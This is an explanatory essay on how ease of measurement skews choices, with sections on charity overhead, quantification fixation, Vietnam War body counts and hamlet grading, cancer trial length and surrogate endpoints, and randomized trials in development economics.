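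A later study in the same paper helps to explain why overhead is so easy to judge. People found overhead easier to judge as a ratio, which can only run from 0 to 100 per cent. A donor who reads "60 per cent overhead" therefore knows the range of possible values, like Hsee's students who knew the range of distortion. Cost per life saved has no such limits, so a donor who reads "five lives saved" is like the students who did not know the range.

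Caviola and colleagues also found that people seem to value low overhead for its own sake. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, therefore overstated the results when it concluded from the experiments that people care about saving lives and not about administration costs. Better information would not change the minds of donors who value low overhead for its own sake.

The main result has replicated at least once. *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) repeated the first study with charities for people and for animals. Overhead was again easier to judge when people saw one charity, and those who saw two again gave according to cost-effectiveness. FORRT's *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, an entry in a register of replications, lists this as the only attempt so far.

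Telling donors what is normal may help them judge charities, as it helped people judge CD players. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola and colleagues (2020) found that lay people think charities differ much less in effectiveness than they do, and that correcting this belief can increase giving to the more effective ones.

But donors may not want the information. *Quantitative biases* describes a laboratory experiment by Metzger and Günther in which participants could buy information about an aid organisation before giving. Only 28 per cent bought any. Information about the aid's impact was the least popular kind, and it did not change the average donation. Information about administration costs led people to give less. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the donors, though, because overhead did affect how much good a donation would do in this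 experiment. The researchers had explained that cutting administration costs from 40 to 10 per cent would increase the money reaching recipients by half.

The overhead studies complicate the claim that choosing by what is easy to judge favours carefully measured work. As *Quantitative biases* points out, a charity that pays for an evaluation of its own impact adds to its overhead. Donors who penalise overhead, a number taken from the accounts, therefore discourage charities from gathering evidence of what they achieved.

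### A number beside a description

All these studies gave a value for the neglected attribute of both options, such as the number of entries in each dictionary or the number of lives each charity saved. Real proposals are often less complete, and one may have its main benefit described only in words.

In *Does Counting Change What Counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with about 23,000 people on choices in which only some of the information was numerical. In a typical experiment, participants chose between two employees, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the company. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number, and showed the other in words or as a picture. People shifted towards whichever employee was better on the numerical attribute. The researchers called this "quantification fixation", and also found it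 in hiring choices with real money at stake and in charitable donations.

The researchers argue that people give more weight to numbers because numbers are easier to compare. People can see at once that 80 is more than 60, but they have to think about how much better "very likely" is than "likely". A sensible person might also give a description less weight because it is vaguer than a number, but this cannot easily explain the results with pictures, since the length of a bar can carry nearly as much information as a percentage.

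These people saw their options side by side, so joint evaluation did not protect them. It may even have contributed to the problem, because comparing two options draws attention to numerical differences. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued that people comparing two jobs may choose a tedious one paying $70,000 over an interesting one paying $60,000, even if the interesting one would make them happier. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* lists one replication of that work, with mixed results. People who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 exaggerated the difference in happiness, but did not exaggerate differences in kind.

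The choice between bed nets and ministry reform has the same form as the choices in these experiments, since only the nets come with a number. A funder who sees the two proposals side by side has a large number for the nets but still no comparable number for the reform.

The experiments can't show how large the bias would be when a funder compares nets with reform. Their participants had information about both attributes and gave too little weight to one. A funder often has no reliable information about the reform, and giving little weight to an unsupported claim may be reasonable, as the arithmetic of shrinkage showed. Chang and colleagues add that a funder with good information about the reform may still neglect it because it is in words rather than numbers.

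One possible remedy is to present both benefits in the same form. A funder could ask for a rough range for the reform as well as for the nets, or describe both in words before looking at any figures. This is plausible because changing the form of the information changed people's choices in the experiments, but people can also trust a rough number more than they should.

### Comparing proposals in practice

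For a foundation, considering each application as it arrives is closer to separate evaluation, and holding funding rounds is closer to joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues point out that researchers also usually choose their own projects one at a time. They think joint evaluation is better in most cases because it makes trade-offs explicit.

Their main reservation is that someone comparing two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop may buy the uglier pair because it sounds slightly better. At home there is no other pair to compare the sound with, but the speakers are still ugly. This problem matters much less for grants, because whether a child survives malaria does not depend on how the donor later feels about the grant.

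Comparing options can help even when neither has a figure attached. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people judged the importance of two problems, a bone marrow cancer among the elderly and cyanide fishing on coral reefs in Asia. The fishing got higher ratings from people who saw only one of the problems, but the cancer got higher ratings from people who saw both. This is because people who see one problem compare it with others of its kind, and the cancer seems minor for a human disease while cyanide fishing seems serious for an environmental problem. A foundation with separate health and environment teams may make the same mistake, because each team sees only its own kind of proposal.

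Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and professional grantmakers may do better. Hsee suggested that people in the ice cream trade would not be fooled by an overfilled cup, because they know what a given amount of ice cream is worth. By the same reasoning, a health economist who reads cost-effectiveness estimates every week should be able to judge one without comparing it with another. But knowledge may not fully protect against this effect. In one study that Hsee and colleagues review, business students' preferences among job offers changed depending on whether they rated the offers separately or together, although they presumably had some idea of what graduates like them earned.

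Experts also do not always choose the option with the higher number. *Quantitative biases* describes a study of screening for colon cancer in which one test would save 1,000 lives if everyone received it. A more effective test would save 1,100 lives for the same money, but only half the population could have it. Among prospective jurors, 56 per cent favoured the less effective test, as did 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making. Most of them defended their choice as fairer, so it was probably a considered judgement and not a misunderstanding of the figures.

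The most relevant evidence on professionals comes from *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024), in which officials in US government agencies valued public programmes that differed in impact. Their valuations rose much less than proportionally with impact, but they became more sensitive to it when they saw two programmes side by side. Every programme came with figures for its impact, so the officials had figures to compare.

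## Body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

Unlike the officials in that study, American commanders in Vietnam often could not take their figures as correct. The war has become the standard example of the McNamara fallacy. In the usual story, Robert McNamara and his generals counted enemy dead because bodies were easy to count, ignored what Vietnamese villagers thought, and lost the war as a result. Wartime records support the first of these claims better than the other two.

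### Counting the dead

In the Second World War, a commander could judge progress by how far the front line had moved, but South Vietnam had no front line. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, lived among the villagers, and North Vietnamese units could withdraw to bases in Cambodia.

In February 1966, McNamara and the Secretary of State gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander, a set of goals for the year, including wearing down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Planners called the point when losses would overtake recruitment the crossover point. They could not tell whether it had come without counting the dead, so the strategy depended on the body count.

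*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a doctoral thesis by an American army officer, sets out the counting rules. A confirmed kill required the body of either a male of fighting age or anyone known to have carried arms. A male civilian of fighting age also met this definition. Units were not supposed to report probable kills. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so two patrols could count the same one, and after heavy shelling some officers accepted canteens in place of bodies.

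Headquarters sometimes announced enemy casualties without waiting for a count. Late in 1965, after a nine-day siege of a camp at Pleiku, Westmoreland's chief of staff wanted a figure for a briefing, but the camp's commander had not yet sent anyone outside the wire. By the time the commander reported 40 enemy casualties, headquarters in Saigon had announced about five times as many.

### When the count became a target

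Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A count of enemy dead may be a fair guide to a unit's success as long as nobody's career depends on it. Once superiors reward high counts, soldiers can raise them by reporting deaths that never happened or counting dead civilians as enemies. They can also choose operations that kill more enemies over operations that protect villages, and then even an accurate count is a poor guide to the unit's success.

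Superiors in Vietnam rewarded high body counts. When McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he expressed displeasure that its count was lower than another division's. The 25th Infantry Division ran a "Best of the Pack" contest in which a platoon earned 10 points for each "possible" body and 200 for each captured radio, and lost 500 for each American killed. Fifty possible bodies therefore offset one dead American, although the official rules did not allow units to report possible bodies. But according to HistoryNet, Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th for part of the war, neither knew its body count nor much cared about it.

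The evidence that units inflated their counts is strong, but nobody knows by how much. Analysts in McNamara's own department estimated that enemy deaths were 29 per cent below the official count for 1966 and 34 per cent below it for 1967. They could not say how much of the gap came from double-counting, dishonesty or dead civilians. But Daddis also mentions several detailed studies that concluded the counts were probably too low.

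The generals mostly distrusted the body counts. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 64 per cent replied. Jones (2026), in an essay on Kinnard's book, reports that 61 per cent of respondents thought body counts were "often inflated". This is only opinion, but these men had little to gain by discrediting figures that had made their own units look good.

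It is harder to establish whether the target also changed how units fought. In 1970 the army's general counsel examined the accusation that pressure for high body counts had led troops to break the rules protecting civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it. Later research found that similar incentives in Colombia led to civilian deaths. Donald Siebert, who commanded a brigade in Vietnam, described a milder form of the pressure. Siebert's superior did not press for high counts, but low counts still led Siebert to review the brigade's tactics and intelligence. Siebert found nothing wrong and concluded that the enemy had been avoiding contact.

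Siebert's experience suggests that even an honest body count would not have reliably shown how well a unit was doing. One army report found that the enemy had started 88 per cent of the fighting, and a Pentagon study found that the enemy lost many men only when it chose to stand and fight. A low count could therefore mean that a unit was failing, or that it had made its area too dangerous for the Viet Cong.

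The command's own figures should also have raised doubts about the crossover point. The command recorded 57,000 enemy deaths in the first half of 1966, yet its estimate of enemy strength rose by 52,000 between January and August, to 282,000. If these figures were right, the enemy had replaced all its losses and grown by more than a fifth.

### Grading the hamlets

In autumn 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control and win over its people. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967 and covered about 13,000 hamlets, the small settlements that made up villages. Each month about 250 American district advisers graded their hamlets from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators, including Viet Cong activity, local defences, health, schooling and the work of local officials.

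Each adviser had to grade an average of 37 hamlets, and few advisers spoke Vietnamese. They were also under pressure to show progress. One lieutenant lowered the security grades of some hamlets after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and had to explain the decision to several colonels. Another adviser, after a similar experience, said "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet". The command gave the grades to the press as evidence of progress before it had established that they were reliable.

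Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets. From July 1969, advisers instead answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a computer worked out the grade by a secret formula. This made the grades harder to manipulate, but the formula was partly arbitrary. The designers set some of its probabilities by surveying military officers, whose answers varied widely. They threw out the extreme answers and averaged the rest.

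Air force planners used the overall grade as one of several factors in choosing where to bomb, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, so a poor grade could decide whether a hamlet was bombed.

### What the bombing did to the hamlets

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) estimates the effects of the bombing by comparing hamlets that narrowly got a better grade with hamlets that narrowly missed it. This comparison was possible because the formula rounded its results.

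The computer sorted most of the answers into 19 topics. For each topic, it began by treating all five grades as equally likely, then used the answers to work out how likely each grade was. Counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1, it calculated the expected score and rounded it to a whole number. It then combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade, which was the only result planners saw.

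Suppose there were only two topics, and the computer averaged the two rounded scores and rounded the average down. A hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.5 would get 5 and 5, for a grade of A, while one scoring 4.7 and 4.49 would get 5 and 4, for a B. The two hamlets are nearly identical, but the second is more likely to be bombed. Comparing hamlets just above and just below such a threshold, a method economists call regression discontinuity, is almost as good as assigning the grades at random.

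The computer never saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from the advisers' answers and the probability tables. The answers survived on tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a case involving IBM, and the tables were in uncatalogued papers at an army base in Washington.

From the quarter after the grade until the Americans withdrew, hamlets just below a threshold had air strikes or shelling near their homes in 4.4 percentage points more months than hamlets just above it. They were also about 2.8 points less likely to be in the more secure of the two groups into which the economists sorted all hamlets. Dividing 2.8 by 4.4 gives 0.64, so being hit every month instead of never lowered a hamlet's chance of being in the secure group by an estimated 64 points. The average hamlet was hit in 26 per cent of months, which lowered its chance by 0.26 × 0.64, or about 17 points.

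The same method gives these estimates for particular outcomes:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
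| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The bombing therefore strengthened the insurgents and weakened the government it was meant to protect. A bombed hamlet also became less secure, so it got a worse grade the next quarter and was more likely to be bombed again.

Several checks support this reading. Hamlets on either side of a threshold were alike beforehand. In 1969, when the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them, falling just below a threshold made no difference to later bombing. The economists found no sign that the grade directly affected where ground troops or aid teams went. Advisers may have misreported what happened after bombing, but military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction.

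The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. The estimates are imprecise because the difference in bombing at the threshold is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the results for attacks and civic organisations are just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The estimates also apply only to places that planners bombed because of a grade, so they are little guide to the effects of strikes on targets for which planners had good intelligence.

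The air force preferred to judge its work by sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped, which measure effort. The bombing's effect on Viet Cong recruitment went unassessed, although the data for studying it were already in the command's computers. Dell and Querubin got similar results when they simply compared more heavily bombed hamlets with others, allowing for other characteristics. A wartime analyst could have made a similar comparison and seen a warning sign, though it would have been hard to tell whether bombing caused the insecurity or followed it without the comparison at the thresholds. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, suggested in 1970 that full use of the hamlet data might have to wait for academics.

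The same paper also compares two services that measured success differently. The army favoured body counts and ammunition fired, while the Marines tracked their work on local security and development. Near the boundary between their regions, the Viet Cong attacked hamlets on the Marines' side less often. But the Marines also used less firepower and placed small units in villages, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the choice of measures.

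### Would better figures have changed the war?

The high command relied on the body count less than is usually claimed. War on the Rocks, drawing on Daddis, points out that Westmoreland was wary of its accuracy and that headquarters collected more than 180 measures. In this account, the worst distortions occurred in the field. Daddis blames the command for collecting too much data and analysing too little of it. The hamlet system alone generated about 90,000 pages of reports a month.

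Officials did eventually measure political attitudes. From March 1970, Vietnamese interviewers questioned 15 people in each of six randomly chosen hamlets per province every month about security, local officials and the war. But the surveys began the year after American troop numbers peaked, which weakens this defence. In 1966, when Westmoreland was putting his strategy into practice, the command's reports did not cover attitudes.

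The McNamara fallacy also describes McNamara himself poorly. When President Johnson asked in December 1965 whether victory was uncertain whatever the military did, McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic." Late in 1966 he argued that the enemy's morale was unlikely to break even if the casualty figures were right. He kept asking for body counts, but he also commissioned the hamlet grades to measure what the body counts missed. He left office in 1968, before planners began using the computer's grades to choose targets.

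Better figures might not have changed the strategy. Marine General Victor Krulak warned McNamara in 1966 that a count of Viet Cong killed could be "a dubious index of success" if the killing devastated friendly areas. Westmoreland replied that the Marines' approach needed too many troops and left large enemy units free to attack. This disagreement was about how to fight, and it would have remained under any system of measurement. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Johnson that bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would blunt the charge that the administration had not done all it could, so evidence of failure would not have answered his argument.

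The Americans also faced an enemy that could replace its losses, and supported an ally that many Vietnamese saw as the successor to French colonial rule. No metric would have removed either problem. But a government that knew what its bombs were doing to marginal hamlets could have stopped bombing them, even if it still lost the war.

The record clearly supports the first of Yankelovich's four steps, measuring what is easy to measure. It also supports the second, since the command left attitudes out of its reports in 1966 and later graded hamlets with partly arbitrary numbers. The third, presuming that what is hard to measure is unimportant, fits some field officers, who had a year or less to show results and little to show for pacification. It fits Westmoreland less well, because he put pacification second for a different reason, arguing that large enemy units had to be beaten first. The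 fourth, denying that what is hard to measure exists, has almost no support, since officials spent years trying to measure security and loyalty, though they made too little use of the data.

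## Cancer drug trials and the length of follow-up

Survival after cancer treatment is easy to measure once enough years have passed, unlike loyalty in a Vietnamese hamlet. Cancer research therefore offers a way to test for a bias towards near-term work separately from any bias towards measurable work.

Budish, Roin and Williams carried out that test in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). They noted that US regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs in five years, all for the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended survival from 10.3 months to 12.3 months. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

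### Patents and the length of a trial

To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a firm usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that patients who take it live longer. A trial can show this sooner when patients have little time left. One prostate cancer trial published in 2011 enrolled men whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years in all. Another published that year enrolled men whose cancer had not spread, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private firm paid for the first trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

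A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug firms nearly always file before trials begin, because a rival might otherwise patent the drug first. If a firm filed on the day its trial began, a 3-year trial would leave it 17 years of monopoly and an 18-year trial only 2. Patients still benefit from the drug after the patent expires, but the firm then loses most of the profit to cheap copies.

In the simplest version of Budish and colleagues' model, the share of a drug's useful life that the patent protects is

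1 − d^(T − L)

where T is the length of the patent, L is the number of years between filing and sale, and d is the weight on each year relative to the year before. The weight is below 1 because of discounting and because a better drug may come along. If d is 0.95, the patent protects 58 per cent of the useful life of a drug that took 3 years to test, but only 10 per cent for one that took 18.

Society also prefers a drug that arrives sooner, so some preference for short trials is sensible. The bias arises because a firm's reward falls faster than the drug's value to society as the trial gets longer. Managers who care too much about early profits would make the bias worse, and would create one even if patents never expired. Budish and colleagues could not tell whether patent expiry or managers' focus on early profits matters more.

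Neither cause involves the McNamara fallacy. A firm may know that a drug for early-stage cancer would save more lives and still reject it because it would earn too little.

### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

The economists matched a National Cancer Institute register of trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. Nearly 12,000 trials accepted patients with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to distant organs), about 10 per cent of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 accepted patients with localised cancer, about 70 per cent of whom survive that long. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

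Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Greater demand for drugs for the deadlier cancers doesn't seem to explain this, because the gap was slightly larger, at 9 to 11 per cent, after the economists allowed for the number of patients or the years of life lost. The gap was also similar when they compared stages of the same cancer, or different cancers at the same stage.

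Barker, in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, objects that the register is not a random sample of cancer trials, and recommends the larger government database ClinicalTrials.gov. The warning about the counts is fair, but Barker did not test whether the link with survival disappears in the other database. Budish and colleagues also found the link among drugs that the FDA had approved, a result that does not depend on the register. Barker's figures do complicate the mechanism, because about 81 per cent of the company-sponsored trials in ClinicalTrials.gov were in the early phases, which typically follow patients for six months or less. If survival affects the number of these trials, it is probably because firms don't start testing a drug when they expect the final trial to take too long.

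### The comparison with blood cancers

Early-stage cancer might also attract fewer trials because it is scientifically harder to treat. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted surrogate outcomes. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome it is thought to predict. In leukaemia, blood counts and bone marrow tests can show remission long before anyone knows how long the patient will live.

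Among 39 approved cancer drugs, the FDA had relied on surrogate endpoints for 92 per cent of those for blood cancers and 53 per cent of the rest. Blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. By the paper's estimates, the difference falls to roughly 60 to 80 per cent after adjusting for market size.

For blood cancers, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher went with about 11 per cent more trials, while for other cancers it went with about 11 per cent fewer. Among patients with very poor survival, for whom a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about the same number of trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials among these patients too.

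This is good evidence that shortening trials increases research, but a government trying to save as many lives as possible would also do more research if results came sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 per cent fewer privately funded ones. Essentially all the trials longer than 20 years, the length of a patent, were publicly funded.

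The extra drop in private trials fits the predicted bias, but may not show how large that bias is. Public funders may deliberately take on the long trials that firms avoid, which would widen the gap between public and private trials. Many public trials also test new uses for existing drugs, so they may partly follow what firms have chosen to develop. About half the trials had no record of who paid for them.

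The history of cancer prevention supports the same conclusion. The FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Two, including tamoxifen for women at high risk of breast cancer, relied mainly on publicly funded trials. The other four relied on surrogates. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines showed that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, so they did not have to wait for cancers to develop.

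### Years of life lost

Budish and colleagues also used blood cancers to estimate how many years of life were lost because of long trials. Between 1973 and 2003, five-year survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers that started at the same level. If the others had kept pace, their survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In these data, raising five-year survival from 0 to 100 per cent adds 8.1 years of life, so a 13.2-point rise adds about 1.07 years per patient. Applying this method to each group of Americans diagnosed in 2003 gives a total of about 890,000 lost years of life.

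This figure is very uncertain. The economists valued a year of life at $100,000, and their 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or between 70,000 and 1.7 million years of life. They also attribute all of the extra improvement in blood cancer survival to shorter trials. Among cancers with very low survival in 1973, survival improved about equally for blood cancers and other cancers, which supports that assumption, but doctors may have found longer-lasting blood cancers easier to treat for some other reason.

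Budish and colleagues point out that even an exact figure for the loss would include more than the bias. Some of the loss comes from the wait itself, which would have discouraged even a perfectly public-spirited funder.

Policymakers could also correct the bias without shortening trials. A 1984 US law lets some firms extend a patent by half a year for each year of trials, up to a maximum of five extra years. An 18-year trial would then leave 7 years of monopoly instead of 2, which is still far less than a short trial leaves. Starting the patent when the drug goes on sale would remove the bias caused by lost patent time, but managers would still be impatient. Public subsidies for long trials could address both causes.

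### How well early measures predict survival

A surrogate can make long-term work assessable only if it is valid. Prostate specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, rises with the extent of prostate cancer but does not cause the cancer to spread. A drug could therefore lower PSA without helping anyone live longer.

For this reason, it is not enough that patients with better early results tend to live longer. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* explains that, across trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate must also have larger effects on survival. Researchers measure this with R², the share of the variation in survival effects accounted for by effects on the surrogate. Germany's health technology institute considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72, and invalid if the upper end is 0.49 or less.

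Few surrogates in recent reviews meet the higher standard. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy for Adenocarcinoma* found an R² of only 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.45) for the time until blood tests show that prostate cancer has returned after radiotherapy. A version that also counts deaths reached 0.56, but it includes part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* found an R² of 0.69 (0.39 to 0.87) for the time until scans show that metastatic prostate cancer has grown or the patient dies.

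The same surrogate can also work differently with different treatments. Across 32 trials in advanced liver cancer, *Surrogacy of one-year survival for overall survival in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma* found an R² with overall survival of 0.58 for survival without progression and 0.27 for tumour shrinkage. For immunotherapy in liver cancer, *Correlation between surrogate endpoints and overall survival in unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma patients* found 0.35 and 0.11. The 0.35 is based on nine comparisons and has a confidence interval from 0 to 0.97, so survival without progression could be anything from a nearly useless surrogate to a nearly perfect one.

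Some surrogates track overall survival more closely. In *Meta‐Analysis of Recurrence‐Free Survival or Disease‐Free Survival as a Potential Surrogate Endpoint*, Anyaduba, Reardon and colleagues found that recurrence-free or disease-free survival correlated strongly with overall survival in operable oesophageal cancer, though they caution that correlation alone does not confirm a surrogate.

A review cited in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* found that only 14 per cent of the cancer drug approvals that relied on surrogates later showed a gain in survival. The other drugs may still have extended life, because a trial can easily miss a real effect on deaths. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated trials of cancer screening in which the surrogate was valid. The simulated trials detected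 an effect on the surrogate 76 per cent of the time, but an effect on deaths only 37 per cent of the time.

Decision-makers often use surrogates without checking them. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for. The appraisals used 37 surrogates but gave a measured link to the final outcome for only six.

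Checking a surrogate requires the long follow-up it is meant to avoid. Good surrogates are therefore hardest to establish for prevention and early disease, where they would save the most time. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* found that only 14 of 57 screening trials had consistently reported late-stage cancers at the point when a surrogate would be most useful to policymakers. Firms have little reason to fill such gaps, since their rivals could use the results too. In heart disease, a decades-long US government study in Framingham identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors. After further trials, the FDA accepted blood pressure and cholesterol as surrogates, and firms used them to win approval for most modern heart drugs.

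### The surrogate index

A single early measure may miss much of what a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

Suppose researchers want to know whether smaller classes will raise the high school graduation rate, but so far have only test scores. They first use records of other pupils, old enough to have graduated, to estimate how well earlier scores predict graduation. In an invented example, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. If a trial shows that small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

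The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once the early measures are known, learning whether someone received the treatment would not improve the prediction. It fails if small classes also teach persistence, which helps pupils to graduate but does not show up in test scores. It can also fail if something unrecorded, such as family support, affects both scores and graduation. The index would then attribute some of the effect of family support to the scores. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this error can make a treatment look better than it is, or even a harmful one look helpful. The method also assumes that the treatment groups are comparable, as in a randomized trial, and that early measures predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data.

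Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomized trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that time by 6.4 percentage points. Using the index with only the first 18 months of results and records from three other places, they estimated an increase of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect of the first 18 months would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the benefits faded.

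The match is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the nine-year average included those 18 months. The data also failed a test of whether the early measures predicted employment equally well in Riverside and the other places. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index more broadly on nine long trials in poorer countries. It underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. A funder that used the index would therefore still somewhat favour projects with early benefits. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating it as a reasonable lower bound, but that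 is safe only if no unrecorded factor inflates the prediction.

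## Randomized trials in development economics

Cancer researchers had relied on randomized trials for decades before many development economists adopted them. Economists who favour trials over other ways of judging anti-poverty programmes are nicknamed "randomistas", a name some of them use themselves. The most prominent, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. Banerjee, Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan had founded the Poverty Action Lab (now J-PAL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003. By 2020 the lab listed more than 1,000 finished or ongoing trials in 84 countries, and it ran no other kind of study.

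*Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (Ravallion, 2020) traces the boom through a database of impact evaluations, studies that estimate a programme's effects. Researchers published about 9 a year on poorer countries between 1981 and 1999, and about 271 a year between 2000 and 2015. The searches probably missed many early studies without randomization, so the true increase was smaller. About 60 per cent of the studies since 2000 used randomization, and 333 randomized ones came out in 2015 alone. *Breakthrough to Policy Use* (Kaufman, Glassman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the database held more than 10,000 impact evaluations of all kinds by April 2022.

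Whether trials dominate development economics depends on what one counts. The Nobel committee said that experimental methods "entirely dominate" the field (quoted in Manning, Goldman and Hernández Licona, *The impact of impact evaluation*, 2020). But Dean Karlan, in *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor* (2026), cites an analysis by Jessica Leight in which trials made up only about 25 per cent of published development papers from 2021 to 2025. Both claims can be nearly right, because trials are the most common way to find out whether a programme works, but many development economists study other questions.

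### Which projects economists evaluate

Ravallion's main criticism is that randomization is feasible only for a non-random subset of policies. A trial requires giving a programme to some people and withholding it from others. That is fairly easy with a private good such as a textbook or a bed net. It is much harder when the benefits spread to everyone nearby, when the policy needs a tax, or when the results take a long time to appear. Researchers can rarely choose at random where a government builds a highway, and they can't give half a country a new trade policy. If they insist on trials, their findings, however accurate individually, will not represent development policy as a whole.

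Ravallion's best example is deforestation. Households that cut down their trees don't pay for the harm to the climate, and the textbook remedy is a tax on cutting. But governments are unlikely to let researchers impose a tax at random. A trial in Uganda instead paid randomly chosen forest owners to leave their trees standing, which a local charity could do without the government. The trial was sound, but it tested the policy that was easy to randomize, and its result can't simply be applied to a tax. Payments make forest owners richer and a tax makes them poorer, so the two may change behaviour by different amounts.

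One can test the charge by comparing what donors fund with what researchers evaluate. Marie Gaarder of the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which runs the database, made this comparison for aid between 2008 and 2017:

| Sector | Share of aid | Share of impact evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Government and civil society | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| Education | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Transport and storage | 10.5% | 0.8% |
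| Population and reproductive health | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Energy | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Health | 7.1% | 25.3% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Water supply and sanitation | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Social protection | 3.5% | 15.0% |

For the same amount of aid, health had about 47 times as many evaluations as transport. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern in climate aid, where energy, transport and water received more than half the money but only 13 per cent of the evaluations.

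Shares of spending are an imperfect benchmark because one highway can cost as much as hundreds of clinics, yet a study of it is still only one study. Project size could therefore explain part of the gap in transport and energy. It is a weaker explanation for government reform, where projects usually pay for advice and training and seldom cost as much as a highway. The value of an evaluation also depends on how much doubt there is about the project and whether the result would change anyone's decision.

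Researchers do study the neglected sectors. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy, mapped 466 studies that estimated the effects of transport projects and policies. Economists also use other methods where trials are difficult. *The growth of impact evaluation for international development* (Cameron, Mishra and Brown, 2016) covers 2,259 evaluations published up to 2012. In Ravallion's summary of its data, trials made up 93 per cent of the evaluations in health, but less than a third of those in transport, energy and economic policy. Gaarder's figures cover evaluations by every method, so other methods have reduced the gap but not closed it.

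Whether the popularity of trials caused the gap is less clear. In 2012 the World Bank's own evaluators reported that its staff had incentives to assess projects that were "easier" to evaluate. They also blamed fear of negative results and a poor understanding of evaluation, neither of which has much to do with randomization. Ravallion adds that governments prefer to have programmes evaluated when they expect a politically safe answer.

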